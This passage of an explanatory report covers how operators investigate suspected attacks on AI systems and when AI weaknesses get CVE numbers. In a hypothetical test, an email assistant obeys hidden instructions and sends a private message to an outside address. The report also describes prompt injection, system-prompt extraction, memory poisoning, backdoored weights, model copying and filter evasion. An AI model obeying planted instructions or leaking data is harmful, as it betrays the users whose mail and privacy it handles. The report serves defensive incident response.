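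Suppose that 2% of the provider's unexplained drops in accuracy are attacks, so the odds of an attack start at 2 to 98. This figure and those that follow are invented. The provider then learns three things.

- A search for innocent causes finds none. Such searches find the cause in 80% of innocent cases and so fail in 20%. If they always fail when there was an attack, the ratio is 100/20 = 5.
- The failures depend on one trigger. This is true of 60% of attacks and 2% of innocent cases, so the ratio is 30.
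- A model file has changed, apparently without authorisation, because nobody can find a record of approval. This happens in 50% of attacks and 1% of innocent cases, so the ratio is 50.

The table shows the probability of an attack after each step, for three different starting points.

| Evidence so far | Starting at 0.2% | Starting at 2% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds no innocent cause | 1% | 9% | 36% |
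| Failures also depend on one trigger | 23% | 75% | 94% |
| File also changed without approval | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The failed search raises the probability of an attack from 2% to only 9%, although it looks like strong evidence to the people who carried it out. Most unexplained drops are still innocent, because innocent causes were so much more common to begin with. Finding an innocent cause doesn't quite rule out an attack, because that cause may be plausible but wrong. If a search turned up such a cause in 10% of attacks, finding an innocent cause would lower the probability from 2% to about 0.25%.

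Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that one clue doesn't make another more likely, either among innocent cases or among attacks. This assumption can easily fail. Engineers find common faults first, so the innocent causes that remain after a search tend to be unusual, such as the Claude Code bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. Unusual faults are more likely to depend on one condition. If 10% of them do, instead of 2%, the ratio for the trigger falls from 30 to 6, and the probability of an attack after two clues falls from 75% to 38%.

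The file change may not be independent of the trigger either. An engineer who patches a file in a hurry might skip the approval record and also introduce a bug that affects one kind of message. If 20% of the remaining innocent cases involve such a patch, the ratio for the file change falls from 50 to 2.5. The probability of an attack given all three clues is then about 60%, compared with over 99% in the simple calculation.

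The way engineers search for a trigger can also inflate its ratio. If they check 1,000 words and report the one most common among the missed messages, that word will often seem strongly linked to the misses just by chance. They can guard against this by testing the suspected trigger on fresh messages.

### How sure an operator must be before it acts

The probability at which an operator should act depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that escalating a harmless anomaly to the security team costs 1 unit and missing an attack costs 20. If the probability of an attack is p, escalating costs (1 − p) × 1 on average, and not escalating costs p × 20. Escalating is cheaper if

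20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21, or about 5%

In the example, the provider should therefore escalate as soon as the search for innocent causes has failed, when the probability of an attack is 9%. This assumes that escalating prevents all the damage. If the security team could prevent only half of it, the threshold would be 1/11, or 9.1%, and the case would barely meet it.

The same calculation gives a different threshold for each action. If acting needlessly causes a loss F and failing to act causes a loss M, the threshold is F / (F + M). The losses below are again invented.

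| Action | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the logs, prompts and model files | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Escalate to the security team | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Restrict the system's permissions | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Declare that someone attacked the system | 9 | 1 | 90% |

With these costs, the provider should copy the evidence for every unexplained drop, because even the starting probability of 2% is above the threshold for doing so. It should restrict the filter's permissions once it has found the trigger, whether the probability is then 75% or 38%. Only the declaration depends on whether the clues are independent, because 99% is enough to declare an attack and 60% isn't. The provider can therefore preserve evidence and contain damage before anyone declares an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends making forensic copies before containment.

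It also advises operators to set their own decision thresholds in advance. Few operators will be able to estimate costs this precisely, but a rough ranking of actions by cost still helps if somebody on duty has permission to take them. Gekker and colleagues want operators to decide beforehand who may isolate a system or pause its training.

### Two defaults

Many teams start from a default assumption instead of calculating probabilities. One default is "fault until shown otherwise", where engineers treat an anomaly as a technical problem unless they find signs of an attacker. The other is "attack until excluded", where the security team handles every anomaly from the start.

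The best reason to assume a fault is that the assumption is usually right. The published investigations of model quality mostly found the companies' own mistakes, which engineers who know the system can often correct in hours. Suspecting an attack takes up the security team's time and can send engineers after the wrong cause, as when Cloudflare's engineers first pursued a denial-of-service attack that didn't exist. A company that treats users or staff as suspects may also have to search their messages and account records. An attack is also a convenient explanation for a company that has made a mistake, so there is some value in requiring stronger evidence for it.

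The argument for assuming an attack is that treating one as a fault can do harm that an operator can't undo. Evidence disappears while engineers look for a bug, and a routine rollback or retraining may destroy more of it. Meanwhile, an attacker can copy data or create a second way in. Attackers also have a reason to make their work look like drift and, unlike faults, can adapt to an investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the randomness in AI systems can give an attacker plausible deniability.

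Which default does less harm depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. The table compares the total harm from 1,000 anomalies, in units of one needless escalation. It assumes that a team that starts by assuming a fault recognises every attack too late, and that a team that starts by assuming an attack escalates every anomaly at once. The last column shows a compromise, in which engineers run the search described above and escalate whatever they can't explain. It assumes that the delay in escalating an attack does a quarter as much harm as missing it, and that the search itself does none.

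| Share of attacks | Cost of a missed attack | Fault until shown otherwise | Attack until excluded | Search, then escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 40 | 998 | 210 |
| 2% | 20 | 400 | 980 | 296 |
| 10% | 20 | 2,000 | 900 | 680 |
| 2% | 200 | 4,000 | 980 | 1,196 |

Assuming a fault is best when attacks are very rare and do limited damage. It is better to assume an attack when missing one would be catastrophic, as it might be for an agent that can move money or control machinery, because even a short delay then does too much harm. In cases between these two, which probably include a spam filter, a quick search before escalating avoids most needless escalations. Copying the evidence automatically would make the delay from the search less harmful.

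Another problem with "attack until excluded" is that an operator may never be able to exclude an attack, because a careful attacker can produce the same records as an innocent change, as the argument about spam filters showed. A team that took the rule literally would never close a case. In practice, the team needs a stopping point, such as when it has found an innocent cause, reproduced the failure from it, and confirmed that the repair ends the problem. If the remaining probability of an attack is then below the threshold for escalation, the team can hand the case back to the engineers and keep the evidence for a fixed period.

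### Who did it

Investigators can be nearly certain that an attack occurred and still know little about the attacker. The Coalition for Secure AI makes identifying the actor a separate part of an investigation, alongside judging whether the attack was targeted or opportunistic and comparing it with known threats. Identifying the actor also requires different evidence. A replay can confirm that a poisoned document caused an assistant's bad advice, but finding out who wrote the document requires account records, payment details or help from another company.

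The cause can narrow the list of suspects. Dehghantanha's survey sorts attackers on AI agents into five classes: outsiders with no special access, people who control content the agent reads, attackers who tamper with components from suppliers, insiders, and attackers who have taken over an outside service. A change to the spam filter's model file would point to an insider or someone using an insider's account. Other attacks do little to narrow the list. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an attack in which ordinary conversation is enough to make an agent store false memories that later mislead other users, and notes that such attacks are hard to attribute because the attacker needs no special access.

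Suppose the provider is 99% sure that somebody attacked the filter, and the access log shows the change came from one engineer's account. If 40% of such attacks involve stolen passwords, the probability that the engineer did it is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%. This is enough evidence for the provider to restore the approved file, reset the password and check what else the account touched. To dismiss the engineer, it would need other evidence, such as whether the login came from her computer and where she was at the time.

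## When a weakness counts as new

Once an operator has found the weakness behind an attack, it has to work out whether the weakness is new, because that determines who else needs to know. If the supplier has already published a fix, the operator only has to install it. If nobody has described the weakness before, other companies may be exposed without knowing it. The same question comes up when a test reveals a weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

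### Four possible findings

The examples in this table involve a spam filter that reveals how it scored each message, which helps spammers write messages it will accept.

| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Known weakness, exploited again | Spammers collect the scores, although the supplier released a fix months ago | Install the fix and check for earlier misuse |
| Known weakness, reopened by an update | The fix hid the scores, but the next version shows them again | Restore the fix, warn customers who have that version, and test every later release for the same weakness |
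| New instance of a known class | Another company's filter reveals its scores in error messages | Report it to that company, which can fix it and publish a record |
| New class | Someone finds a way to manipulate filters that fits no catalogued type of weakness | Warn the makers of similar systems and start work on a defence, since no standard fix exists |

Spammers may have shared an old trick, so a sudden wave of successful attacks doesn't mean the weakness is new. To find out whether an update reopened a weakness, the operator needs to run the same test on the earlier version. Suppose version 5 of the filter should hide the scores, and version 6 shows them. If version 5 passes the test, the update reopened the weakness, but if version 5 also fails, the original fix never worked.

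Searching public records can show that a weakness is known, but not that it is new, because the supplier or an attacker may have known about it for months without publishing anything.

### An email filter gets a number

The main public catalogue is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly disclosed weakness a shared reference number. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it with money from CISA. More than 530 organisations, many of them software suppliers, can assign numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

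CVE-2019-20634 is a weakness in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter that put its scores in each email's headers, the technical lines sent with a message. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, explains that an attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of the filter and use it to write malicious emails that would score better. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020). Lowd and Meek had studied how to reverse-engineer a filter 15 years earlier, so this was a new instance of a known class of weakness.

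The record combines the exposed scores, which Proofpoint could fix, with the fact that the filter can be fooled, which no supplier can entirely prevent. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, treat these two problems differently. An organisation that assigns CVE numbers shouldn't treat a way past an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a particular product implements it badly. Under that rule, the exposed scores could probably still get a CVE number, but ordinary spam that slips through could not. Most of the evasion described in this report would therefore not count as a vulnerability, even when it does a lot of damage.

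### One weakness or thousands

Eleven days before the Proofpoint record appeared, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, published a note about a much broader weakness. It affects classifiers trained by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. Almost all neural networks are trained this way. An attacker can change a normal input slightly so that such a classifier gives it a different label of the attacker's choice. One example in the note is from 2019, when stickers on a road surface made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course.

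CERT/CC called this weakness "a vulnerability in the algorithm". It named no suppliers, did not score the severity and knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which means adding manipulated examples to the training data, but warned that this only makes attacks harder. Researchers had been publishing on such attacks for years, but listing them in a vulnerability database was new in 2020.

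The note raises a problem of counting. If the weakness belongs to the method, there is one vulnerability, and one record covers every product that uses it. If it belongs to each trained model, there are many thousands. The CVE rules have a test for a similar case, in which a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functions or specification:

- If there is no secure way to use them, all the affected products share one number.
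- If there is a secure way, each product known to use them insecurely gets its own number.

A training method isn't a product, so the test applies only by analogy. Under it, CERT/CC's weakness would get a single number, because no known training method removes it. If researchers found one that did, every product that didn't adopt it would have its own vulnerability, even though the product itself hadn't changed. Faster computers have similarly made old encryption methods insecure, and the rules let assigning organisations treat such developments as new vulnerabilities or even new types of vulnerability.

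A single record for a whole method is useful as a warning, but an operator can't tell from it which product to repair or when the repair is complete. Separate records would be easier to act on only if the suppliers had different fixes. Under a similar principle elsewhere in the rules, two weaknesses get separate numbers if a supplier can fix one without the other, and one number if this is unclear.

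### What a reporter has to show

To get a CVE number, a reporter needs reasonable evidence of a weakness that someone could exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The weakness must also be public or about to be. Under the rules, the organisations that assign the numbers may not accept or refuse a case solely because it involves AI. The rules also advise against assigning numbers to weaknesses in products that were never publicly available, which would exclude a fraud model that a bank built for itself.

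The rules have no separate section on AI. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook from the programme's AI working group that was meant to clarify when weaknesses in AI systems should get CVE numbers. The group reported that most problems arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models.

CVE-2024-3303 is an application problem that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a report visible only to certain users, from the software-development platform GitLab, according to GCVE's *CWE 1427*. The attack broke GitLab's clear rule about who could read the report. A record from November 2026 is closer to the borderline. It covers a chat assistant in OpsTree REMS that logged-in users could get to reveal its hidden system prompt. That matters if the operator meant the prompt to be secret, but it doesn't by itself expose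 any customer's data.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, argues that AI developers should accept reports of a wider range of flaws, including safety problems that involve no break-in. It proposes a standard form on which the reporter identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and explains which policy or expectation it violates. A chatbot that encourages self-harm could qualify for such a report but would be unlikely to get a CVE number.

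### Evidence when the answers vary

A conventional software flaw can usually be triggered every time, but a language model may give an unsafe answer only once in 50 attempts. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for such intermittent failures. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find out whether a real attacker could succeed. The paper's main example is an assistant that sorts security alerts and can be misled by text an attacker has planted in its sources. If the assistant then understates a serious alert, the test has succeeded, even though nobody broke into a computer.

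A wrong answer is not enough. The tester must also show that a realistic attacker could cause it, and that it defeats a purpose the owner had defined. This is a conceptual proposal illustrated with an example, and its test is wider than the CVE definition because the purpose need not concern security. But the records it calls for would be useful under either definition. An investigator who suspects an update needs five things:

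- a baseline, which means results from the old version on the same inputs
- the number of trials, including those in which nothing went wrong
- the success rate, with its margin of uncertainty
- the exact model version and settings, including the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the tools the model could use
- the security boundary that the system crossed, such as a rule against sending private mail to outsiders

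Suppose a mail provider has an AI assistant that summarises messages and can send replies. The provider tests it with 200 messages containing instructions that the assistant should ignore. It obeys one of them before an update and six after.

| | Unsafe results | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| After the update | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.1% to 6.4% |

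The rate is six times as high, but the counts are small. If the two versions were equally safe, chance alone would split the seven unsafe results six to one 10.7% of the time and seven to none 1.5% of the time, counting splits in either direction. Fisher's exact test adds these to get the probability of a split at least this uneven. The resulting p-value of about 0.12 is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't show that the update caused the rise.

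It doesn't show that the update was harmless either. By the formula in the section on providers' investigations, the provider would need about 430 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. If it ran 400 trials of each and got 2 and 12 unsafe results, the p-value would be about 0.01.

These calculations assume independent trials. If the provider had used 20 messages ten times each, all six unsafe results might have come from one message, and the test would have overstated the evidence. The provider should also run both versions over the same period, as in the rollback test described earlier.

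### One breach can be enough

The provider can prove that a weakness exists without proving that the update made it worse. Suppose the assistant sent a private message to an outside address in one of the six cases. Engineers repeat that test 50 times in fresh sessions with dummy accounts, and the assistant sends the message 12 times. When they remove the hidden instruction and run the test another 50 times, the assistant never sends the message. The breach is reproducible, depends on the instruction, and crosses a boundary the provider had set. Its estimated rate on this input is 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 38%.

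A low success rate may give little protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 3%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at the old rate of 0.5%, the chance is 39%. A provider can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model by limiting how often anyone can try.

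If the single unsafe result from before the update was the same kind of failure, the update didn't introduce the weakness, though it may have made it more common. Even 200 safe results would not have proved that the old version was secure, because they are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. For the same reason, safe results after a repair don't prove that the weakness is gone.

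Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five possible results of a test, which would help the provider decide who should deal with this one. The reproducible breach is a confirmed penetration. If it worked only when the assistant could send mail without asking the user, it would be conditional, and the provider could require confirmation. If the assistant obeyed a hidden instruction but did nothing that mattered, it would be susceptible but not yet penetrated. If the assistant sent mail to the wrong person with no attacker involved, the quality team should take over. The fifth result, no penetration observed, applies only to the attacks the testers tried. To find out whether anyone had already used the weakness against customers, the provider would need the evidence described in the previous section, and European law has its own test for active exploitation.

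### How much belongs on the list

People disagree about how many AI flaws should get numbers of this kind. According to StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, CISA suggested that AI engineers use something like the CVE system to track vulnerabilities in models. A public number gives suppliers a reason to fix a flaw and lets customers check whether they have. Without one, two firms may spend weeks investigating the same weakness, each unaware of the other's work. Under the CVE rules, an assigning organisation that can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign a number so that people can at least discuss the problem.

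StackAware, which advises companies on AI risk, calls CISA's idea a bad recommendation because CVE records already create a lot of noise and AI systems behave inconsistently. The objection about noise has become stronger. The catalogue gained about 48,000 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive described a flood of reports produced with advanced AI models, some of them completely inaccurate. If every successful jailbreak got a number, security teams would have to search through thousands of entries they couldn't act on. The objection about inconsistent behaviour is weaker, because repeated trials can account for the variation.

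NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes AI models, would keep models off the CVE list. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. When attackers copy a model by querying it, for example, NVIDIA blames the application for allowing unlimited queries or revealing too much detail. The Proofpoint record fits this view because the product exposed the scores. A backdoored model fits it less well, because the harmful behaviour is in the weights and the application may have nothing to fix. The CVE rules allow a number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious, including by adding a backdoor.

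OpenAI's (2025) policy is also narrow. The company assigns CVE numbers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and ways around its content policies, which it asks people to report through other channels. It also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers. Customers can't install fixes on those servers, so a number would be less useful to them than one for software they run themselves. But without a number, they can't look up whether a weakness affected them last month, and they would need that kind of record to explain a change in a rented model's behaviour. Other suppliers' rules vary. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) classifies suppliers' disclosure policies by their AI-specific exclusions, severity ratings, rewards and reporting channels.

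A narrow CVE list seems workable if other public records cover what it leaves out, and some already do. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists classes of weakness instead of individual cases. Contributors proposed an entry on prompt injection in March and August 2023, and a further submission in June 2024 led to CWE-1427. By mid-November 2026, 29 vulnerability records cited it, according to CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. This count understates the problem because, under the entry's guidance, some jailbreaks and instructions hidden in outside documents belong in other classes.

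MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. An operator can use it to check whether an attack method is already known, but still has to test whether the method works on its own system. None of these catalogues is a public register of unsafe model behaviour, which would be the natural place for the reports that Longpre and colleagues want developers to accept. At a CVE forum in July 2026, participants supported more work on how the programme assigns numbers but reached no clear consensus on broader changes, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).
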